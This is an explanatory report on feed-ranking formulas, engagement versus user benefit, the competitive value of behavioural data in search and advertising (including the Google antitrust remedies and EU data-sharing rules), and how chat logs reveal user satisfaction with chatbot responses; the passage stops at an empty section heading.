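The first insult scores slightly higher than the photo because it is more likely to start an argument. The harsher insult scores far lower than both, although only one viewer in a thousand would report it.

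JOPR explains that the weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as some users concluded after dividing 234 by 0.5. Reports are so rare that a small weight would have almost no effect on the ranking.

The real formula combines about 60 predictions. The system then adjusts the result, for example by reducing scores for repeated posts by the same author and multiplying scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

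Dwell time in a feed includes the time a post stays on screen, even if the user never opens it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* found no sign in the 2023 formula that Twitter predicted whether users would pause on a tweet while scrolling. It considers this a good thing because people can't help staring at trashy content they would never choose to share. X's 2026 code does predict dwell time and gives it a weight of 0.004 per second, so two minutes of expected viewing adds about as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

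Publishing the weights reveals only part of the system. xAI's *X algorithm* says that a version of the Grok language model predicts each user's actions from their history, but X has not released the trained model it uses. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports that outside experts considered one of X's releases not very meaningful because it was unclear what data the AI relied on.

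### When engagement and benefit diverge

Platforms use "engagement" to mean actions such as watching, liking and replying, and often assume that more of it means happier users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want another bowl, or may hope the host takes the crisps away.

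In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a patient self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the patient self decides whether to stay. The patient self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and its interests count as what the user really wants. The average session length and the user's net benefit are

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

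benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item, W is what the user's time would be worth elsewhere, q is the chance after each item that the patient self still wants more, and p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers those they kept watching on impulse, which only waste time.

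The table uses v = 1.2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Average session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.917 | 0 | 12 items | 2.4 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.667 | 12 items | 0 |

An A/B test of session length would show the same 20% increase for both changes, even though one makes the user better off and the other removes the whole benefit of visiting. If the content became any harder to stop watching, the user would quit the app, and the average session would drop from 12 items to zero.

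Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to help its users, so the mistake doesn't depend on greed. Content that is hard to stop watching isn't always bad, since it may also be more valuable. The model shows how a platform can misread engagement, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for such a gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The two sets were usually mixed in random order.

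The table shows how the tweets chosen by the algorithm differed from the latest tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers typically vary. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies by the other side | +0.24 |
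| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But overall, users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose to a plain list of recent tweets, and for political tweets they preferred the list.

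Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study didn't change what anyone saw in daily use, so it can't show lasting effects on their opinions. An experiment with Facebook and Instagram's ranking, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect on political hostility after up to three months. X has replaced its ranking model since 2023.

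### The platforms' reply

The companies accept that engagement is an imperfect guide, but say they already correct for its flaws and that doing so is good for business. Meta tested its survey-trained model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

The ratings are better evidence than engagement that users benefited, because engagement would also have risen if the videos had just become harder to stop watching. But the model was trained to predict answers to this survey, so some improvement in the ratings was likely. The survey asks whether a video matches the user's interests, and a user could say yes and still wish they had spent less time watching.

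YouTube reports that when it demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. This fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people eventually abandon a service that wastes their time. YouTube also says that most viewers don't want recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and that many advertisers avoid them. After it began demoting these videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

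The companies chose which of their own results to publish. The published results show that engagement and satisfaction can rise together, which is compatible with Milli and colleagues finding a gap between the two mainly in political tweets.

YouTube also considers more than satisfaction. It doesn't want to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even if the viewer would be delighted with it. For subjects such as news and science, trained evaluators judge the quality of videos and channels, much as Google's do for search results, and doctors advise on health. A model then uses their judgements to estimate quality across the rest of the site.

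## What behavioural data is worth to the platforms that hold it

Search engines and social platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising. In search, an advertiser usually pays only when someone clicks on its ad. A platform with records of past clicks can predict future ones, and the predictions determine which ads it shows and how much it earns.

### From a predicted click to revenue

Suppose a travel agency bids $2 per click for an advertising slot and a bicycle shop bids $1. The platform predicts that 1% of people will click on the travel ad and 3% on the bicycle ad. If advertisers pay what they bid, then

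expected revenue per showing = bid × predicted chance of a click

The travel ad is worth $2 × 1% = 2 cents each time the platform shows it, and the bicycle ad is worth $1 × 3% = 3 cents. The platform therefore earns 50% more from the lower bid. Over a billion showings, the difference is $10 million.

Data about individual users can add more. Suppose half of the users are cyclists:

| Users | Bicycle ad ($1 bid) | Travel ad ($2 bid) |
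|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 5% click, worth 5 cents | 0.5% click, worth 1 cent |
| Everyone else | 1% click, worth 1 cent | 1.5% click, worth 3 cents |
| Average | 3% click, worth 3 cents | 1% click, worth 2 cents |

A platform that can't identify the cyclists shows everyone the bicycle ad and earns 3 cents per showing. If it can identify them, it shows them the bicycle ad and everyone else the travel ad, and earns an average of 4 cents per showing.

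In many auctions, however, the winner pays only enough to beat the next-best ad. When the platform can't identify the cyclists, the bicycle shop has to match the travel ad's 2 cents per showing, so it pays 67 cents per click (2 cents divided by 3%). Once the platform can identify them, the winner in each group only has to beat an ad worth 1 cent. The platform's revenue per showing falls from 2 cents to 1, even though its predictions have improved.

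This wouldn't happen if several bicycle shops and travel agencies were bidding, because each winner would have a close competitor. Click data is therefore worth more to a platform with many advertisers, and a small rival would probably earn less from the same data.

In *Effect of Disabling Third-Party Cookies on Publisher Revenue*, Ravichandran and Korula of Google (2019) measured how much advertisers pay for behavioural data. Third-party cookies let advertisers recognise the same person on different websites. When Google disabled them for a random sample of visitors to 500 large publishers, the publishers' revenue from those visitors fell by 52% on average. This probably overstates how much cookies add to total advertising spending, because advertisers could spend the money on visitors they still recognised. If every visitor became anonymous, advertisers would presumably spend some of that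 money on anonymous visitors.

### Experiments that withhold data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the largest e-commerce company in China. For some of them, the homepage stopped using personal data to recommend products. Their clicks on recommended products fell by about three-quarters, and sales through the recommendations fell by about four-fifths. The homepage also recommended a narrower range of products, which hurt niche merchants most.

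Customers could still search for what they wanted, so the loss to Alibaba as a whole was probably much smaller. The experiment also compares having personal data with having none. An established competitor already has some data, so the leader's advantage depends on how much the *additional* data is worth, which may be far less.

The estimates for Netflix are more modest. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model of what subscribers watch and used it to simulate other ways of recommending titles. They estimated that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended titles by popularity, and by 4% if it used matrix factorization, the older method that Hu, Koren and Volinsky applied to television viewing. Given the viewing records, a well-known method would therefore preserve about two-thirds of the gain over popularity,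 and Netflix's later engineering accounts for the rest.

Most of the increase in viewing came from showing titles to the right people rather than from making them more visible. Moderately popular titles gained the most, presumably because people find hits anyway and very obscure titles suit few people. These results come from simulations, although the researchers also checked the model against an experiment that randomly altered recommendations. Most of the researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company.

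*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) compared human editors with a recommendation algorithm at a German news outlet. The algorithm could get more clicks than the editors. Data about the individual reader helped it much more than aggregate data about all readers, but additional personal data soon made little difference. The algorithm worked better for readers whose tastes were close to average.

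In the published version, Peukert, Sen and Claussen found that editors did relatively better when the algorithm had little data about a reader. Editors also did better with unexpected breaking news, for which the algorithm had little data to learn from. They calculated that the best combination of editors and algorithm would increase clicks by up to 13%. Sen told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that data could give a news organisation some advantage, but seemed unlikely to give it dominance.

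### Diminishing returns and rare queries

Basic statistics predicts that each additional click will teach a platform less than the one before. If n people see a search result and a share p of them click on it, the typical error in the estimated click rate is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a click rate of 20%, the error in the estimate is 4 percentage points after 100 people have seen the result, 0.4 points after 10,000 and 0.04 points after a million. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. The extra precision also becomes less useful, because once it is clear which of two search results is better, a more exact estimate won't change the order in which the search engine ranks them.

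Facebook found a similar pattern in advertising. In *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook*, He, Pan and colleagues (2014) found that training a click-prediction model on only 10% of the available data reduced its performance by about 1%. On a platform that large, a 1% improvement may still be worth paying for, but it would not by itself keep out a competitor.

Rare queries are different because even a large search engine may have few clicks for them. The US court in the Google antitrust case found that Google collects as much data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing would in 17.5 years, according to *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026). Google therefore collects data about 16 times as fast. The table applies this 16-fold difference to two invented queries, again with a click rate of 20%.

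| Query | Smaller engine | Larger engine |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 100,000 views, error of 0.13 points | 1,600,000 views, error of 0.03 points |
| Rare | 25 views, error of 8 points | 400 views, error of 2 points |

Both engines can easily distinguish a result that 20% of people click on from one that 30% click on when the query is popular, but only the larger engine can do so reliably when the query is rare. The larger engine also has too little data for some queries, but fewer people make those queries.

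In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2022) varied how much data a small search engine's algorithm could use while leaving the algorithm unchanged. With enough data, the engine's results were about as good as Google's non-personalised ones. The overall difference in quality came from less popular queries.

In *Complementarities in Learning from Data* (2023), Schaefer and Sapi studied search records from Yahoo. They found that results for a query improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had longer histories of the people searching. Two search engines with the same number of users may therefore improve at different rates if one has more data on each user.

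Aurélien Mähl, who handles public policy at the search engine DuckDuckGo, told a podcast that it is easy to send someone who searches for Facebook to facebook.com, and that the gap is in unusual and complicated queries. Mähl cited a figure from the US trial, Rijo reports. Of 3.7 million different phrases people searched for on Google or Bing in one week, 93% were searched only on Google and about 4% only on Bing.

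Those percentages make the gap look larger than it is for a typical search. Each phrase counts once, however many people searched for it, so "facebook" counts no more than a phrase that one person typed. Some phrases that only Google received were probably rewordings of ones Bing also received, and a good language model can learn from one wording how to answer another. DuckDuckGo also has an interest in the argument because it wants Google's data.

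### The data feedback loop

The strongest version of the argument about moats relies on a data feedback loop, the cycle in which more users produce more data, which improves the product, which attracts more users. A simple model with two companies shows when this matters. If L is the leader's lead in market share, in percentage points, then

next period's lead = c + g × k × L

Here c is the lead the company's engineering, brand or contracts would give it if both companies had the same data. The number g is how much the extra data from each point of lead improves its product compared with the rival's, and k is how many points of market share that improvement wins.

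If g × k is less than 1, the lead settles at

L = c / (1 − g × k)

| Lead without a data advantage (c) | Strength of the loop (g × k) | Lead after the market settles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 | 20 points |
| 20 points | 0.5 | 40 points |
| 20 points | 0.8 | 100 points (the whole market) |
| 0 points | 0.5 | 0 points |

In the last row, a company's 20-point lead, gained by luck, shrinks to 10 points and then 5. A loop this weak can't sustain a lead by itself, but it can double a lead that has another cause. If g × k is greater than 1, even a small accidental lead grows until the rival has no users.

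Under the formula, giving the rival the same data would reduce the lead in the second row from 40 points to 20. Halving c, for instance by restricting the contracts that make the leader's product the default, would reduce it by the same amount.

In reality g falls as both companies reach diminishing returns, so a loop that is strong in a young market may be weak in an old one. k is low when users don't notice differences in quality or don't bother to switch. That weakens the loop, but it doesn't help a rival, which can't win users by improving its product.

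The economists Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage*, distinguish between learning across users and learning from one user. If a search engine learns from one person's clicks that a repair guide is useful, everyone who searches for it benefits, so new users have a reason to join the largest service. If a music service learns that one listener dislikes saxophones, only that listener benefits. The listener would lose that benefit by leaving, but new listeners gain no reason to choose the larger service.

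*When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), an earlier article for managers, explains when learning from user data protects a company. The protection is strongest when the data adds a lot to the product's value and keeps adding to it for a long time, and when rivals can't buy similar data or copy the resulting improvements. Data that quickly goes out of date gives less protection, because a newcomer doesn't have to match years of past collection.

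*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) models two companies that repeatedly decide how much to invest in quality. User data lowers the cost of improvements, which gives the company with more users an advantage. A rival that expects to stay behind has little reason to invest, and once it stops trying to improve, the leader can invest less too. The market moves towards monopoly under mild conditions, and innovation slows. In the model, requiring the companies to share user data can prevent this.

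Their result makes it harder to interpret evidence about diminishing returns. A modest cost advantage may discourage a rival from investing, even if the leader's extra data improves its product only slightly. But the model doesn't measure how large the effect is in any actual market.

### The sceptics' case

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (2018) that data improves a company's product only if the company invests in using it, much as a factory has to work at learning from experience. He also pointed out that image recognition improved greatly on a benchmark with a fixed number of images, so the progress came from better algorithms and hardware. Varian had an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the evidence doesn't come from Google's own data.

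*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) provides a more direct test by examining how accurately Amazon predicted weekly demand for its products. Forecasts improved as Amazon collected a longer sales history for a product, with diminishing returns. Adding more products to a category generally did not help. Even with the amount of data held constant, forecasts improved over time, which suggests that better models and technology also helped.

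This study fits the evidence on rare queries fairly well, although sceptics often cite it against the idea of a data moat. A long history for one product did help, and it is like having many clicks on one query. If data about other products is a poor substitute for that history, clicks on other queries may also be a poor substitute for clicks on a rare query. The analogy is loose, since Amazon was predicting quantities sold rather than ranking web pages.

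Better models can reduce the need for clicks, though. In its 2025 opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that Google trained RankEmbed, one of its ranking models, on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used, and that the model produced better results, particularly for rare queries. A competitor with far less data than Google might do well with a similar model, if it had the engineers to build one.

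Old data may also be worth little. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) found little evidence that results became less accurate when search engines kept search records for less time. Google's decision to shorten Navboost's record from 18 months to 13 is consistent with this finding. However, neither case shows what happens when a search engine has fewer users to begin with.

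Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, provide the best evidence on how data compares with other advantages. They ran a field experiment with American desktop users and tried several ways of getting people to consider Bing:

| What the researchers did with Google users | Result |
|---|---|
| Required them to choose a search engine | Bing's market share rose by 1.1 percentage points |
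| Paid them to use Bing for two weeks | 33% of those who accepted preferred to continue with it |
| Changed their default to Bing | Many did not switch back |

The compulsory choice moved fewer people than would be expected if switching were the main obstacle. Many users seem to have underestimated Bing until they tried it, and others didn't pay enough attention to change their default. The researchers wrote in ProMarket that Google does offer higher quality, but people overestimate the difference. In their model, correcting those beliefs and removing the other obstacles would increase Bing's share by 15 percentage points. In a January 2026 version of the paper, Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's share would double.

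The researchers also used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much additional data would improve the relevance of Bing's results. They concluded that sharing Google's click and query data with Microsoft may have only a limited effect on market shares. In the simple model above, this means c is large and g × k is small.

This is consistent with Klein and colleagues' finding that data made a large difference to quality. Their search engine was small, whereas Bing already has enough data to have gained most of the benefit on common queries. Bing's results could also improve usefully with little effect on its market share, because people who never try Bing won't notice the improvement.

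### What the US court found

In August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. Google did this through exclusive contracts, under which it paid companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. Collecting large amounts of data was not in itself illegal.

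The court found that these contracts covered about half of all US searches, and that Google paid partners more than $26 billion in 2021. The size of the payments suggests Google didn't expect its data and engineering alone to keep all those users. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, about 80% of searches went to Bing. Some people may use Edge because they like Microsoft's products, so the default doesn't explain the whole figure.

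The court accepted that user data improves search results, especially for rare queries, and Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. The court connected this advantage to the default contracts, which sent so many searches to Google that they deprived rivals of the data they needed to improve. It also gave Google credit for its engineers and business decisions, and considered Google the best search engine in the industry.

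Google's ad profits created a second feedback loop. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, the court found that Google could raise ad prices while losing few advertisers, and that it used the profits to pay for the next round of default contracts. A rival with all of Google's click data would still lack that income.

### What the court ordered

The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and possibly its Android operating system. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that the court rejected both proposals in September 2025. The court instead prohibited exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its data.

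The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued on 5 December, sets out what qualified competitors can get at marginal cost, meaning the extra cost to Google of supplying it:

- **Index data.** For every page in Google's search index, this includes its web address, when Google first saw and last visited it, and a spam score.
- **User data.** This is the data behind RankEmbed and Glue, a system that records how people interact with search results.

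Google must provide the user data at least twice, and the court will decide the number and frequency. In its remedies opinion, the court called the data behind Glue "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage", according to Search Engine Roundtable. Google doesn't have to disclose its algorithms or ranking signals, so competitors still need to work out how to use the data.

Competitors can also show Google's results while they improve their own. In the first year they can do this for up to 40% of their US queries, and the limit then falls over five years. This gives a small search engine a way to attract users before it has much data of its own. The declining limit is meant to stop it from relying on Google permanently.

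Google can still pay to be the default, but only under contracts of a year or less. The court therefore did more to reduce Google's data advantage than its advantage from defaults. If Allcott and colleagues are right that defaults and inattention matter more than data, the remedy may affect market shares less than its supporters hope.

### The position in late 2026

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision letting Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states argue Google could otherwise use the profits of past illegal conduct to buy future defaults.

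Google wants the court to reverse the whole search monopoly verdict. It argues that it won its users by competing on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

They also disagree about how to carry out the existing order. The judgment requires the plaintiffs to consult a technical committee and settle the privacy safeguards before Google shares user data. Google then has up to six months to put the safeguards in place. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told the trial court that some of the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond the remedies order.

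### Europe's duty to share search data

Article 6(11) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer rival search engines anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, on fair terms. The EU does not first have to prove that Google broke competition rules. The requirement has applied since March 2024, but Google's first offer attracted almost no users.

The main problem with Google's dataset was that it left out most rare queries. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that the dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The data was also 4.5 months old on average when a customer received it. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's approach removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. Rivals therefore got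 mostly data on popular searches, where additional clicks help least.

Google had a real privacy problem, because a query that nobody else makes can reveal who made it, for example when someone searches for their own name together with a medical condition. The rare queries that would help competitors most are therefore also the hardest to share safely.

In July 2026 the Commission specified a different method. Google must remove usernames, exact times and other details that could link one person's searches. It must also remove queries that are very long or contain rare terms, such as full names and passwords. Each user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.

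This method looks for rare words instead of rare queries. "Why does my oven smell of fish" could stay in the dataset even if only one person typed it, because all its words are common. A search for an unusual surname would probably be removed. Rivals should therefore receive many more rare queries than before, but not all of them.

Recipients, which may include chatbots with search functions, can get the data for up to five years. Google must wait at least seven days after a search before sharing the data. Apart from that delay, it must give recipients the data as quickly as it gives it to its own teams, as far as is technically feasible. Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services. Independent auditors must check recipients' safeguards before they receive any data and every year afterwards.

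Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said in a statement that the method would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). The Commission replies that the technical measures and the restrictions on recipients together make the remaining risk insignificant.

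Rijo reports that DuckDuckGo's Mähl welcomed the new method but complained that no external auditor will check the costs and filters that Google reports. Rivals might pay more if Google overstated its costs, and get less useful data if it removed too many queries.

Google wanted to base the price on what the data was worth. The Commission rejected this and limited the price to the additional cost of sharing the data plus a reasonable return, with an extra margin only in exceptional cases. The price will therefore be a poor measure of the data's commercial value. Google has to start sharing in January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether rivals' results will improve or whether any users will switch.

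## What behaviour reveals about satisfaction with a chatbot response

A chatbot usually offers one response rather than a page of results, so the user's next action isn't a choice between alternatives. Links are rare in many chatbot products, and a user who clicks one may want to read more or may doubt the claim it supports. Hong and colleagues point out that a user may share a response because they like it or to complain about it.

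Users most often react to a response by sending another message, which may show that they are interested or that the response failed. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user said they would like to know how the chatbot worked, got a general description, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" A language model labelled this a request for something the response should have contained, but the human annotator considered it a new question.

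Search engines can average out ambiguities in user behaviour because thousands of people see the same result. A chatbot writes most responses for one person, so a developer can average only across similar responses and has to decide which ones count as similar.

### Comments in chat logs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked for feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from the Chatbot Arena website. One of them read the first 300 that had more than one user message and discarded those that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared in 77 of the remaining 223, or 35%, which the paper rounds to about 30%.

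The 77 conversations contained 101 cases of feedback. In 37 of them, the user only repeated or rephrased the request, which counts here as implicit feedback. The other 64 were verbal feedback: 31 pointed out an error, 24 asked for something missing and 9 were praise.

The researchers then had a language model, Mixtral, search the same conversations. It marked 134 passages as feedback, and 58 matched the annotator's. Two numbers describe its performance:

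- **Precision** is the share of marked passages that really were feedback: 58 / 134, or 0.43.
- **Recall** is the share of the real feedback that it found: 58 of 101, which the paper gives as 0.58.

It also assigned the right type of feedback in only 38 cases, but it never confused praise with criticism. When the researchers ran it on all 334,319 conversations with follow-up messages, it produced 173,859 examples, about 15 negative for every positive. The annotator would have accepted about 75,000 of them, given a precision of 0.43. The researchers argue that many of the rest are debatable rather than plainly wrong, as in the example above. People disagree about such cases too. When a second annotator reread some of the conversations, the two annotators' agreement on what counted as feedback was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

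Errors on this scale matter less for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for training one, because in training each false alarm teaches the model that an acceptable response was bad. For a comparison, suppose 10% of messages contain real feedback, nearly all of it complaints. A detector with a recall of 0.58 correctly marks 5.8 of every 100 messages, and with a precision of 0.43 it marks about 13.5 including false alarms. If a new version cuts real complaints by a tenth and the false alarms stay the same, the share of messages it marks falls from 13.5% to 12.9%. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting that drop takes about 55,000 responses per version. A perfect detector would need 14,400, and heart reactions, at Meta's rate, would need 1.6 million.

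Nam and colleagues used a simpler detector in their study of Google's developers, a language model that rated the sentiment of each message after the first from extremely negative to extremely positive. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive. The model tended to mistake pasted error messages for anger, so the researchers reran it on only the text the developer had written.

They checked the ratings in three ways:

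- **Human labels.** In a sample that two researchers labelled by hand, the model matched them 75% of the time overall and 85% of the time on negative messages.
- **Thumbs.** Sentiment tended to agree with thumbs ratings, but only 32 messages had both a rating and a sentiment that wasn't neutral.
- **Return visits.** Developers who were more negative in the first four weeks were less likely to use the tool in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back.

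The match on neutral messages was also 75%. The model called three-quarters of all messages neutral, so if a quarter of those did express an opinion, it missed more than twice as many signals as it found.

Sentiment also measures what the developer thought of the response, not whether the response was correct. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be annoyed by correct code they don't understand, or pleased with code that has a subtle bug.

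### Why estimates range from 4% to 88%

Several papers report how often users give feedback in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Its creators offered users free access in exchange for permission to publish the chats. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to look for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, and other researchers reused the labels.

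| Source | Conversations included | Who identified the feedback | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 34 from WildChat, all with follow-ups | People | 88% in the second message alone |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 223 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, all with follow-ups | A person | 35% |
| Wang and colleagues (DRIFT) | 88,920 from WildChat | GPT-4 | 17% |
| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 from WildChat, all with follow-ups | GPT-4o | 12.8% |
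| Sharma and colleagues | 1.02 million from WildChat | Labels from *WildFeedback* | 3.9% |

Most of the gap between 3.9% and the other figures comes from whether the researchers' totals included conversations with only one user message. Most WildChat conversations have only one, so the user could not comment on the response in a later message. Sharma and colleagues included these conversations, while Shi and colleagues left them out. The choice also affects the result for LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Mixtral found feedback in 34% of conversations with follow-ups but only 11.5% of the full million.

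The 3.9% figure also doesn't match its cited source. Sharma and colleagues take their count of 38,992 conversations with feedback from *WildFeedback*, but *WildFeedback* reports 5,447 conversations with satisfaction and 13,582 with dissatisfaction. Even if no conversation contained both, the total would be 19,029, or about 1.9% of all WildChat conversations. The two counts may come from different versions of the dataset.

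The 17% figure adds the 5% of conversations with satisfaction to the 12% with dissatisfaction. It uses the same kind of labels as the 12.8% figure but a smaller set of "unique" conversations, probably because duplicates were removed. Both figures count a conversation twice if the user was dissatisfied and later satisfied, so the true shares are slightly lower.

Automatic labelling also misses many cases. When Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 50 conversations, it found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages, although it was right about 83% of those it marked. It marked 27,711 messages as dissatisfied in the whole dataset. If both rates held there, the real number was roughly 48,000 (27,711 × 0.83 / 0.48).

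Researchers disagree most about what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues read every message in 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and found feedback in the second message of 30 of them. They used the same five types as Don-Yehiya and colleagues, but one of them, "ask for clarification", can cover almost any follow-up question if the annotator thinks a better response would have answered it. Shi and colleagues used a different list, which includes joking with the chatbot and sharing personal details as signs of satisfaction.

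For practical purposes, the figures on verbal feedback agree better than they seem to. Perhaps a third of conversations with follow-ups contain something a careful reader would call feedback, automatic tools find about half of it, and conversations without follow-ups contain none. These figures don't measure how many users were satisfied. Satisfied users are underrepresented because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, people comment more when they are dissatisfied.

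### Repeats and skims

Hong and colleagues searched for signs of dissatisfaction that don't depend on the user saying anything about the response. Their 40,000 sessions with Tencent's assistant contained the following:

| Signal | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing it | 4,773 |
| Skimming the response | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the response | 187 |
| Clicking dislike | 65 |

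They found repeats and rephrasings by measuring how similar each message was to the one before it, and they found complaints and dismissals by searching for fixed phrases. A language model then checked the matches.

A skim is a follow-up that arrives too soon for the user to have read the response. The rule has two conditions:

time until the next message / length of the response < 0.15 seconds per character

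time until the next message < 30 seconds

The first condition corresponds to reading more than about 400 Chinese characters a minute. For a response of 100 characters, any follow-up within 15 seconds counts as a skim. The limit rises to 30 seconds at 200 characters, where the second condition caps it. Responses in the benchmark average about 800 characters, so for a typical one, any follow-up within 30 seconds counts as a skim.

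The researchers set these thresholds from skims that came just before a dislike. That makes the rule plausible, but they had few dislikes to work with, and users who click dislike may be unusually impatient. As with dwell time in search, the rule also penalises quick answers, because someone who finds what they need in the first line and immediately asks something else would count as skimming.

Repeats outnumber dislikes by 159 to 1, but they are harder to interpret. The assistant supports role-play and casual chat, where users may repeat a message to get a different reply. A user might also resend a message after losing the connection. Repeats and rephrasings make up 93% of all the signals, so the data's usefulness depends mainly on how many of them reflect a bad response. Complaints and dismissals are much clearer, but there are only six of them for every dislike.

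The end of a conversation is also ambiguous. In a random sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded poorly to the complaint. A developer who treated silence as satisfaction would count those conversations as successes.

### Whether AI judges notice dissatisfaction

If language models could predict from the conversation whether a user was satisfied, developers could estimate satisfaction for every response, including those that got no reaction. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 1,000 responses with positive feedback and 1,000 with negative feedback. They gave the models the conversation up to the response but not the user's reaction.

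| Model | All correct | Correct on good responses | Correct on bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Tencent's model, trained on user feedback | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

All 26 untrained models rated responses too positively, and DeepSeek V3 rated almost every response as good. Hong and colleagues suggest that models are better at detecting factual errors than the faults these users disliked, such as a lack of sympathy or long-windedness, which was the most common failing in the data. Adding a "neutral" option made the ratings worse, because many models then labelled the difficult bad responses neutral.

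Half of the test responses were bad, but the share is probably lower in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 responses disappoint the user. Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 62 of them, along with about 98 of the 900 good ones, so only 39% of its flags would be right. Tencent's trained model, which was more accurate on the balanced test, would flag 72 of the bad responses and 161 of the good ones, so only 31% of its flags would be right.

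Stronger models have come out since this test, but no judge is likely to reach 100%. Two people can react differently to the same response, and the conversation may not show which of them is reading it.

### Training on complaints

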